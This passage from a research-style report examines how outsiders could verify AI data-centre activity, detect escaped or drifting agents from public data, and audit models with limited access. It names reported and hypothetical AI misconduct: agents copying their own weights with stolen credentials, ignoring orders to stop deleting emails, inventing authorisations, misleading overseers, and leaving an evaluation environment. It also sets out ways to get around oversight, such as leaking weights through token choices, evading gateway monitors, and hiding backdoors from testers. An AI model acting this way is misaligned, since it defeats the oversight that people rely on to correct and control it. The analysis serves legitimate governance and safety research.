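In a June 2026 version of the paper, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records if 0.1% of the records were false. This works well against large-scale deception, but stealing a model would involve a much smaller share of false records. At full load, the data centre sends 1,260 PB a year, and a 1 TB model is less than a millionth of that. If the operator sent the weights openly in ordinary messages and invented records to explain them, 3,200 random checks spread over the year would have about a 0.25% chance of finding one of those records. A 96% chance would take about four million checks. An inspector who chose records by size or destination might do much better.

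Cankaya and colleagues consider it a more serious weakness that replay is not exact, because of the same small rounding differences that API testers encountered. The checking facility would have to tolerate these differences, so the operator could hide data in its choices between almost equally likely tokens. Citing earlier research, they estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak. In a cluster of 200,000 processors at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days even if every answer passed its check.

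Exact replay would close this gap. It is already possible on identical hardware with identical software and batches, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software intended to make answers independent of the batch. The operator would have to log the hardware, software and batch for every answer. Faking hardware failures would leak much less, about 1,000 bits a day, because the operator could encode a message only in the points where answers broke off.

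### Work that the record would not reveal

The gateway records results that leave the building, so it would not directly detect a hidden training run whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks could also rule out hidden work, because the declared work would have left the cluster no time for anything else. That holds only if the declared work nearly fills the cluster. If it takes 60% of the capacity, the inspector would need power measurements or taps inside the cluster to find out whether the other 40% was idle.

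The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateways. Radio signals, power lines and changes in heat can carry small amounts of data, so inspectors would have to monitor the building too. The gateways do not limit hidden instructions coming in, since users' prompts can contain almost anything. Cankaya and colleagues leave others to decide which declared work an agreement should permit.

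Nobody has built the device yet. The researchers ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic in their storage estimate. They note that other engineers have built equipment that cleans message headers at 100 gigabits a second, and that stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades. They expect a prototype to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The prototype would also need testing by people trying to defeat it, which the researchers recommend but have not done.

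Even a perfect gateway would record traffic only at the data centre where it was installed. An operator could declare one site, pass every check there and train the forbidden model at another. Inspectors would have to find the second site by other means.

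## Looking for uncontrolled AI systems in public data

If an AI system escaped its operator's control, there might be no declared data centre to inspect. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether outsiders could find such a system through open-source intelligence. This term, which is unrelated to open-source software, means drawing conclusions from publicly available information such as social media posts, company filings and internet records.

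The researchers, a team in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, reviewed the literature on open-source investigation, cyber threats, AI safety and technology governance, then interviewed 14 unnamed practitioners. They did this over 12 weeks alongside other work, and call the result a preliminary assessment of feasibility. They divided the interviews by topic, so their chapter on infrastructure draws on four interviews and their chapter on behaviour on three. Any consensus they report about behaviour is therefore among three experts at most.

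### An escaped agent and a drifting one

Bollinger and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree and consider two scenarios. In the first, an agent leaves the environment its developer built for it and gathers resources. In their hypothetical example, an agent inside an AI company uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers, then pays for more computing with money it earns by reporting software bugs.

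In the second scenario, an organisation gives an agent access to important systems and the agent drifts from its purpose. For example, a defence ministry lets an agent manage military supplies. The agent pursues efficiency, reroutes deliveries on its own judgement and gives its overseers plausible explanations. Six months later, a disruption leaves forward positions short of supplies.

Only the first scenario requires abilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated when Bollinger and colleagues were writing in June 2026. They see a small-scale version of the second in a December 2025 incident, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro received a routine task, deleted and rebuilt a working environment, and caused a 13-hour outage.

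An escaped agent has to get computing power, which brings it into contact with outside companies. A drifting agent uses only the access it already has, so it makes no unauthorized connections that others could notice. An outsider would have to infer the drift from its effects, such as a ministry's contracts going to fewer and fewer suppliers.

### Twelve traces and their ratings

The team lists 12 observable traces and rates each one twice. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace with current methods, allowing for agents that hide or imitate it. Value is how much the trace would reveal if the analyst found it. Eight of the 12 are:

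| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other servers | Low, or high with regulatory access | High |
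| Contracts, budgets and filings that suggest an institution is drifting | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

Continuous activity is rated a low-value signal because an agent can easily imitate office hours. Interviewees mentioned an agent that worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but they expected later agents to simulate lunch breaks and holidays.

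Excessive thoroughness rates much higher. One interviewee said that a human attacker who is short of time might disguise a single function in a program, whereas an autonomous AI might disguise the entire codebase. This is plausible, but a person who tells an AI agent to disguise a program also saves time and might get the same result. The same interviewee expected attacks that combine people and AI to become normal. Excessive thoroughness may therefore indicate that an AI did the work, but not whether anyone controlled it.

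Incident databases are easy to search, but their dependence on news coverage can distort a count. For example, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single database entry for a news story about more than 300 separate incidents, so anyone counting entries would count them as one.

### Why outside connections are hard to see

An unexpected connection to the outside would be strong evidence of an escaped agent. The team suggests looking for one in three public sources: passive DNS records, which list the addresses that domain names have pointed to; certificate transparency logs, which list the security certificates issued to websites; and information about who hosts which server.

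These sources mainly describe servers that have names, so they would probably include a website that an escaped agent set up under a new domain. An agent that only connected to an existing service would need no new domain or certificate, and passive DNS records do not normally identify the computer that looked up a name. For instance, the ROME agent's own cloud provider detected the remote-access channel it opened through the provider's firewall.

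Private companies hold the records that would reveal such connections, namely cloud providers' logs, bills, API records and network flow data. The feasibility rating therefore rises from low to high with regulatory access. The report's summary gives a more optimistic view than the rating, listing this trace among three priorities that analysts can pursue with existing methods and without help from AI developers or security agencies.

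It is also unclear how an independent monitor would get the records. One interviewee thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way. Bollinger and colleagues, however, think mandatory disclosure is unlikely to succeed politically. They recommend voluntary sharing with incentives, modelled on how banks exchange signs of fraud, and expect this to take years to establish.

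### Four ways to deploy an agent

What an outsider can see also depends on where the agent's model and tools run. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements:

| Deployment | Where it runs | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted | In an organisation's own cloud environment, usually with a model reached through an API | Almost nothing, unless someone exposes a dashboard or log by mistake or staff use unapproved tools |
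| Embedded | Inside a product that a software vendor supplies to many clients | The vendor's general security and any published list of software components |
| Hybrid | Tools on a local machine, model at a provider | Name lookups and connections to the provider |
| Fully local | Model and tools on the operator's own hardware | Close to nothing, apart from flaws in published code or leaked data |

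Only the hybrid arrangement produces signals visible to outsiders in normal operation. A cloud-hosted agent produces them only when somebody makes a mistake, and those from an embedded agent contain more information about the vendor than about the agent. A client that uses an embedded agent can't see much more than an outsider can, because it receives a filtered view of its own activity. Only the vendor can see that the same fault is affecting hundreds of clients at once.

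Even with hybrid agents, an outsider has to be on the network path to see which computers are connecting to Anthropic or OpenAI, so a journalist or a charity with only a web browser cannot see this.

### Watching the route to the large providers

One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". According to the director, a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 graphics processors, and some designs need 72 or more. Few organisations run such machines at scale, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send each step of its reasoning to one of them, however well it disguises its other activity. Another interviewee expected rising hardware prices to concentrate the models further, and said the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

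The main objection is that legitimate software makes the same connections. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is not a reliable signal and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. Their estimate of how much output an agent produces suggests that few agents would reach an unusual scale. They put a highly active agent at 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. At the roughly 200 bytes per token that Cankaya and colleagues estimated for streamed answers, that is 1 GB a day, about as much data as an hour of streamed video. A small team of programmers using coding agents could easily produce as much.

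Several interviewees doubted that better analysis would solve this. A software engineer said it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people who use the same devices and connections. A security engineer said that despite years of work on automatically detecting unusual behaviour, "we never really succeeded at that", and that signatures of known threats had worked better. An uncontrolled agent may also behave just like a permitted one and produce the same traffic, differing only in its authorisation.

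The other objection is that an agent with a local model sends no such traffic. Interviewees did not consider this urgent, because they found that models on consumer machines costing less than $5,000 reasoned poorly. But an agent could get more powerful hardware without using a large provider. Eight graphics processors fit in a single server, which an agent could rent or break into and use to run a downloadable model. Its reasoning would then never pass through the monitored companies.

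British internet providers already have to keep certain records for a year. As a cheap first test, Bollinger and colleagues suggest checking whether anonymised totals from those records reveal anything useful about AI traffic. The totals might show a trend, but they would not identify the machine behind it.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Only the top trace on the team's list has a large body of data. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches X for posts in which people share evidence of AI systems misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the project's first results. Shaffer Shane was also the expert adviser to Bollinger and colleagues, so their high rating of this method is not fully independent.

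The Observatory was looking for scheming, which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer. They also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only in conflict with those goals. Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four stages:

| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI and a problem or strong reaction, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
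| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

Many of the 183,420 posts that both research teams describe as transcripts may contain only a vague complaint and a picture, because the filter was deliberately broad.

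The highest score, 8, went to an agent that had proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit request to do anything like this. In other incidents, one agent deleted hundreds of emails despite repeated orders to stop, and another invented a message from its user authorising it to publish a website.

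Most cases were weaker, with 516 of the 698 incidents scoring exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. The researchers also acknowledge that the most harmful incidents, such as deleted databases, may result from incompetence. An agent that misunderstands "clear the cache" and erases a whole drive may not have concealed anything.

To check the scoring, two people and several language models rated 52 selected posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.70 between the two people and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because averaging two people's ratings cancels some of their individual errors. Fewer than 1 in 200 posts pass, so a sample of 52 is too small to establish how often the model wrongly accepts one. If it wrongly accepted 0.2%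 of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes.

### What users notice and choose to share

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and the number that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Growing interest in the subject does not fully explain the increase in incidents.

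It still doesn't follow that AI systems were misbehaving more often. The count is a product of several quantities:

incidents counted = uses of AI × share that go wrong × share users notice × share they post on X × share the filters keep.

The Observatory's count depends on how much people use agents and how often they post good evidence of failures, as well as on how often agents fail. If people used agents twice as much and were 2.45 times as likely to post good evidence of a failure, the count would rise 4.9-fold even if agents failed at the same rate. Several new agents came out during those five months, including the popular OpenClaw framework. Agents also tend to leave a written log that a user can photograph, and incidents with such evidence score higher. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models as possible causes of the rise, and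 say that their method cannot separate them.

Later figures did not rise steadily. The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But it had counted 319 in the month to 12 March. If the counting method stayed the same, the monthly total fell by about half between March and June, then returned to about its March level in July.

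People who post on X about AI are more likely than most to work in technology, so coding agents are probably over-represented and uses in hospitals or government under-represented. Employees often can't publish what happens at work. Posts can also mislead, because people can fake screenshots or leave out the instructions that provoked an answer, although a link to the original chat is much harder to fake. Some of the behaviour is also staged. Interviewees told Bollinger and colleagues about a social network advertised as only for AI agents, where people appeared to be running or directing many of the accounts.

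The most serious bias is that users can post only what they notice, so successful deception is not counted. The 698 incidents are a sample of failed or careless concealment, and a fall in the number could mean that systems had become more honest or better at hiding.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applies a narrower test. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five, its actions could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, but one that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue.

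AI companies hold far more data than the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. These episodes are not comparable with the Observatory's incidents, and many may be trivial, but they suggest that little of the relevant behaviour reaches social media.

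### No confirmed case to test the methods on

Nobody has shown that the 12 traces can detect an AI system outside human control. When Bollinger and colleagues published their report on 23 June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case to test the traces on, so the ratings of feasibility and value are informed opinions. The Observatory's data show that people can collect reports of misbehaviour on a large scale, but not that the other 11 traces work, or that any of them would reveal an escaped agent in time to stop it.

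The July intrusion at Hugging Face soon provided something closer to a test case. It began when OpenAI's agents left the environment of an internal security evaluation, according to *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's warning scale, which covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same problem.

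The July break-in resembles the start of the first scenario, but it only weakly supports using public data, because Hugging Face had records of its own systems that outside analysts could not have consulted. Three incidents are also too few to measure a detector's recall. Even if a method had caught all three, its true recall could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

Bollinger and colleagues recommend releasing agents in controlled exercises to find out what traces they leave. They would also like security teams to record whether an attack involved AI. One interviewee said teams don't do this now because it doesn't help stop the attack. The exercises could be used to measure recall, the share of agents that monitors detect. Measuring false alarms would require a large sample of ordinary AI traffic, most of which is in private logs that outside monitors cannot yet obtain.

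## Why the same outside data can fit different internal states

An outsider could close some gaps in the evidence from earlier cases with more logs, larger samples or better instruments. Other gaps would remain even with a perfect record of everything that entered or left a system, because different internal states can produce the same record. Much of the theory behind this dates from the 1950s and early 1960s.

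### Moore's machines

In 1956 Edward Moore asked what experimenters can learn about a machine when they can observe only its inputs and outputs. The machines he considered have a finite number of states, and fixed rules determine their outputs and how each input changes their state. An experimenter sends a sequence of inputs, records the outputs and tries to work out which state the machine started in.

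Moore proved that this is sometimes impossible. As the University of Auckland text *3.5 Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains, there is a machine in which an experiment can distinguish any two states, yet no single experiment can determine the starting state. Svozil, in *Finite automata models of quantized systems*, describes a simple machine with a similar property. It has three states and three possible inputs:

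| Starting state | Output for input 1 | Output for input 2 | Output for input 3 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A machine with three states, numbered 1 to 3, outputs 1 if the input matches its state and 0 otherwise. Any two states are distinguishable. Input 2, for example, separates state 2 from state 3. But every input sends the machine to state 1, so only the first output contains information about where it started. If the first input is 1 and the output is 0, the machine began in state 2 or 3, and no later input can reveal which. If the three starting states are equally likely, the best strategy identifies the right one with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

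Moore also pointed out that this limit disappears if the experimenter has several copies of the machine in the same starting state. Sending input 1 to one copy and input 2 to another always identifies the state. People who test an API can often do something similar, because a new conversation normally starts without any memory of earlier ones. This may not be possible with an agent that has persistent memory, because the questions can become part of that memory and affect later answers, unless somebody with access to the deployment copies the memory first.

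### Machines that no finite test can rule out

Moore's other main result is that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment (Fields 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*). A finite set of experiments alone therefore can't identify the machine, even with extra copies of it.

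Suppose a tester sends at most 1,000 inputs to each copy of a machine. A second machine could count its inputs, behave exactly like the first for 1,000 of them and then give different answers. The tester's results would fit both. The second machine needs extra states to keep count, so a known limit on the number of states might rule it out. But experiments alone can't supply that limit, because they can only show that a machine has at least a certain number of states.

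Fields gives the example of a Geiger counter that typically records 3 counts a second both one metre from a certain cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source with four times the activity. The reading depends on the source's strength and its distance from the counter, much as a connection count depends on the number of requests and how long they last. A second instrument that measured distance would distinguish the two sources, but other differences could still go unmeasured.

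This result is less damaging in practice than it may sound, because it applies to every science. Fields emphasises that researchers can still build and test models, and that Moore's theorem only rules out treating a model as proven complete. Nobody would normally suspect a machine of counting to 1,000 before changing its behaviour, but the suspicion is more reasonable with AI systems, because a dishonest provider has a motive to make a system behave well for as long as a test lasts.

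Even unlimited experiments cannot distinguish some machines from each other. In *Deterministic Automata*, Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) compare a machine that has two states with a machine that has one, where every state always outputs 0 and never changes to another. They also prove that every machine has a smallest equivalent, which is unique apart from the names of its states. An outsider could recover at most this smallest equivalent from inputs and outputs.

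Two models could give the same answers and have different histories. The difference doesn't matter to a customer who cares only about the answers, but it might matter a great deal to an investigator who wants to know whether a developer used stolen training data. The programs that behaved alike on office computers were easier to tell apart, because an observer could look up the addresses they contacted.

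### Kalman's observability condition

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept of observability for systems that change gradually instead of jumping between separate states. A system is observable if an observer who knows its rules can calculate its internal state from its outputs.

The test is simplest when each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values. For a system with n variables, the observer writes the first n outputs as weighted sums of the variables' starting values. The system is observable if these equations have only one solution, which happens exactly when the matrix of weights in these equations has rank n.

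Consider an invented server with two variables, its load L (requests an hour) and the number of wrong answers E it gives in an hour. The observer can measure only the load:

next L = 0.8 × L

next E = 1.1 × E

output = L

The first two outputs are L and 0.8 × L. Their weights on L and E are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0), which gives a determinant of 1 × 0 − 0 × 0.8 = 0, so the system is not observable. The number of wrong answers, E, grows almost tenfold in a day without affecting any reading. This is a simplified version of Claude's decline in 2025. If E halved every hour instead, the observer could safely assume after a while that it was close to zero. Engineers call a system detectable when everything hidden from the observer shrinks toward zero.

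Now suppose users repeat some of the questions that received wrong answers, so that

next L = 0.8 × L + 0.1 × E.

The weights become (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1), the determinant is 0.1, and the system is observable. From two readings, the observer can calculate

E = 10 × (second reading − 0.8 × first reading).

Readings of 1,000 and 820 imply 200 wrong answers in the first hour. But if the second reading is too high by 8 requests, the true number is 120. The observer also has to know the rules precisely. If the load naturally falls to 0.82 of its previous value instead of 0.8, a server with no wrong answers would produce the same two readings.

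Nobody outside an AI company could apply this test directly to a language-model service, because they don't have its equations and neural networks don't follow such simple ones. But the test suggests that it is useful to ask whether a hidden quantity affects anything the observer measures. An observer also rarely needs to know the whole state. Even in the first version of the example, the observer knew the load fully.

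### Fano's bound on guessing

Observability is a yes-or-no property, but most outside signals give only partial information. In the early 1950s, Robert Fano derived a minimum error rate for guessing a state from such a signal.

Suppose a system has ten equally likely states. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information. If the metadata provide 1 bit, 2.32 bits are missing. Now imagine a helper who corrects every guess. The helper first reports whether the guess was right, which provides at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, the helper names the true state from the other nine, which provides at most log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits. Together the corrections have to make up for the missing information, so if e is the error rate,

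2.32 ≤ 1 + 3.17 × e.

Any classifier using the same signal therefore has an error rate of at least 1.32 / 3.17, or about 42%, however much training data it has.

Many signals lead to error rates well above this 42% minimum. A signal that only separates the ten states into two groups of five also provides 1 bit, but the observer must still guess among five equally likely states and is wrong 80% of the time. To get close to 42%, the signal would have to indicate the correct state about 58% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise.

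When errors are rare, learning whether a guess was right provides much less than 1 bit. The full version of Fano's inequality therefore replaces the 1 with

h(e) = −e × log₂ e − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e).

In the traffic benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the number of bytes in bursts provided 3.02 of the 3.32 bits of information needed to tell ten models apart. If that estimate is exact, a classifier that used only these byte counts would misidentify the model at least about 3% of the time.

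Both calculations assume that the states are equally likely and that the list of them is complete. Real error rates can be higher if the list is incomplete, which is the closed-world problem. When one state is far more common than the others, a low error rate doesn't show that an observer can detect the rare ones. If 1 session in 10,000 is abnormal, an observer who always guesses "normal" is wrong only once in 10,000 sessions but never finds an abnormal one.

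### Current state and disposition

People who rely on an AI system often want to know its dispositions, meaning what it would do in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. Until somebody enters that phrase, the model's answers, message sizes and response times can be the same as those of a model without a backdoor.

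A tester cannot feasibly try every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 3.2 × 10²⁶ sequences of five tokens. A tester who sent a million prompts a second, each testing a thousand sequences, would need about 10 billion years to try them all.

Random testing gives some assurance about ordinary use. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real traffic produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day on a service with 10 million daily requests. The estimate applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who knows the secret phrase that triggers a failure and can use it at will.

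Behaviour that no input has triggered cannot be observed from outside, but the training that produced it might be detectable. For example, a tester who had recorded a model's log-probabilities before it was fine-tuned could detect the change by tracking them, but would still not know what the altered model would do.

### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

How much these hidden dispositions matter partly determines whether black-box access is enough for an audit, which is a structured evaluation of a system against set criteria. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Queries can reveal a failure by finding an input that causes it, but they can't show that no such input exists.

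Black-box auditors also can't examine a system's parts separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference would matter if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself is unreliable, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also correct the behaviour the tests measure and leave the underlying flaw in place.

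White-box access lets an auditor look for dispositions more directly. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety measures.

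Casper and colleagues also consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't, but white-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier on the model's activations to detect whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence than the examples that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. It isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remained an unsolved problem.

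In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices, and that the same is true of a training procedure or an architecture. Documents about any of these are therefore only indirect evidence of how the finished product behaves, while its answers are direct evidence about the system people use. Cen and Alur compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car, and an audit with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part.

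Black-box tests have practical advantages too. An auditor can use the same test on systems with different designs, repeat it cheaply and try situations that haven't occurred, all without seeing trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access.

Neither paper treats black-box access as sufficient for every audit, but they differ on how much more access auditors should normally get. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets with technical and physical safeguards, such as an interface that runs the auditor's analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

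Like API tests, black-box audits are direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice only if the provider gives the auditor the same system as everyone else. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they describe audit results as guaranteed to match that behavior.

The access an audit needs also depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. A regulator who has to prove that a hiring system discriminates may be able to do so with enough black-box examples, but a developer who has to prove that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour cannot do so with good answers alone, however many there are.

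### Predicting activations from outputs

If outputs revealed enough about a model's activations, an outsider could get some of the benefits of white-box access without the provider's permission. *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test of this idea on GPT-2, an open model with 124 million parameters.

The experimenter gave GPT-2 100 short texts, totalling 1,539 tokens. At each token, GPT-2 gives every possible next token a score, and the experimenter summarised these scores with three numbers that describe how uncertain, lopsided and spread out they were. The experimenter then used a simple statistical model to predict GPT-2's activations from the three numbers, along the internal direction in which the activations varied most. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.36 at the input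 layer and rose to 0.65 at layer 11, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.68.

The post overstates this result by interpreting it as recovering about 40% of the variance in the model's internal structure. The figure comes from squaring the rank correlation of 0.65. A rank correlation measures whether two lists are in a similar order, and its square is not the share of variance explained. The result also concerns a single axis, while each GPT-2 layer has 768 dimensions. A strong relationship is unsurprising in the last layers, because the model calculates its output scores from them.

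The experimenter also used the scores of all possible tokens, whereas commercial APIs provide far less. The experimenter proposes applying the method to closed models and estimates a 60% chance of a correlation above 0.4. Outsiders could not check that prediction, because measuring the correlation requires the hidden activations. The post is weak evidence about current systems because its results come from one small, old model and LessWrong's automated screening rejected it.

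Even a much higher correlation would not let auditors answer their questions, because the axis summarises how the model processed those 100 texts. Two models could match on all of them but respond differently to a secret phrase. The post also suggests using the method to detect changes in a model, but log-probability tracking already does this without estimating activations.

### How confidence falls with access

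Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the question of access to investigations after an incident. Their process model has four phases: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the findings. At each phase, they list what is possible with white-box, grey-box and black-box access. They return to their invented case of the financial assistant that steered clients towards a fraudulent product, and grade what each investigator could conclude:

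| Investigator | Access | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | White-box | Links the behaviour to poisoned training examples | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | The stored document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the checks on the assistant's tools ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could be in the model or in its inputs | Low |

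Values in a chip's memory may last for less than a single request, and the full prompt usually disappears unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last much longer and often explain the most about the cause, but they are usually held by the developer. The people who first notice the harm therefore often have the least access to the evidence that would explain it. In the invented case, the provider has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, so new tests would examine a different system.

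These grades are judgements about a fictional incident, not measured error rates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations. They also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce, so even the provider's "high" confidence is not proof.

The regulator's "low" grade combines two separate questions. If the regulator had the original conversations with reliable timestamps, it could be confident that the assistant gave the harmful advice, but much less certain which version of the model had produced it, and why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, timestamped record that links each observed behaviour to the model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Such a record would identify the version and narrow down the possible causes. The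 European Union's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but does not define a record of this kind.
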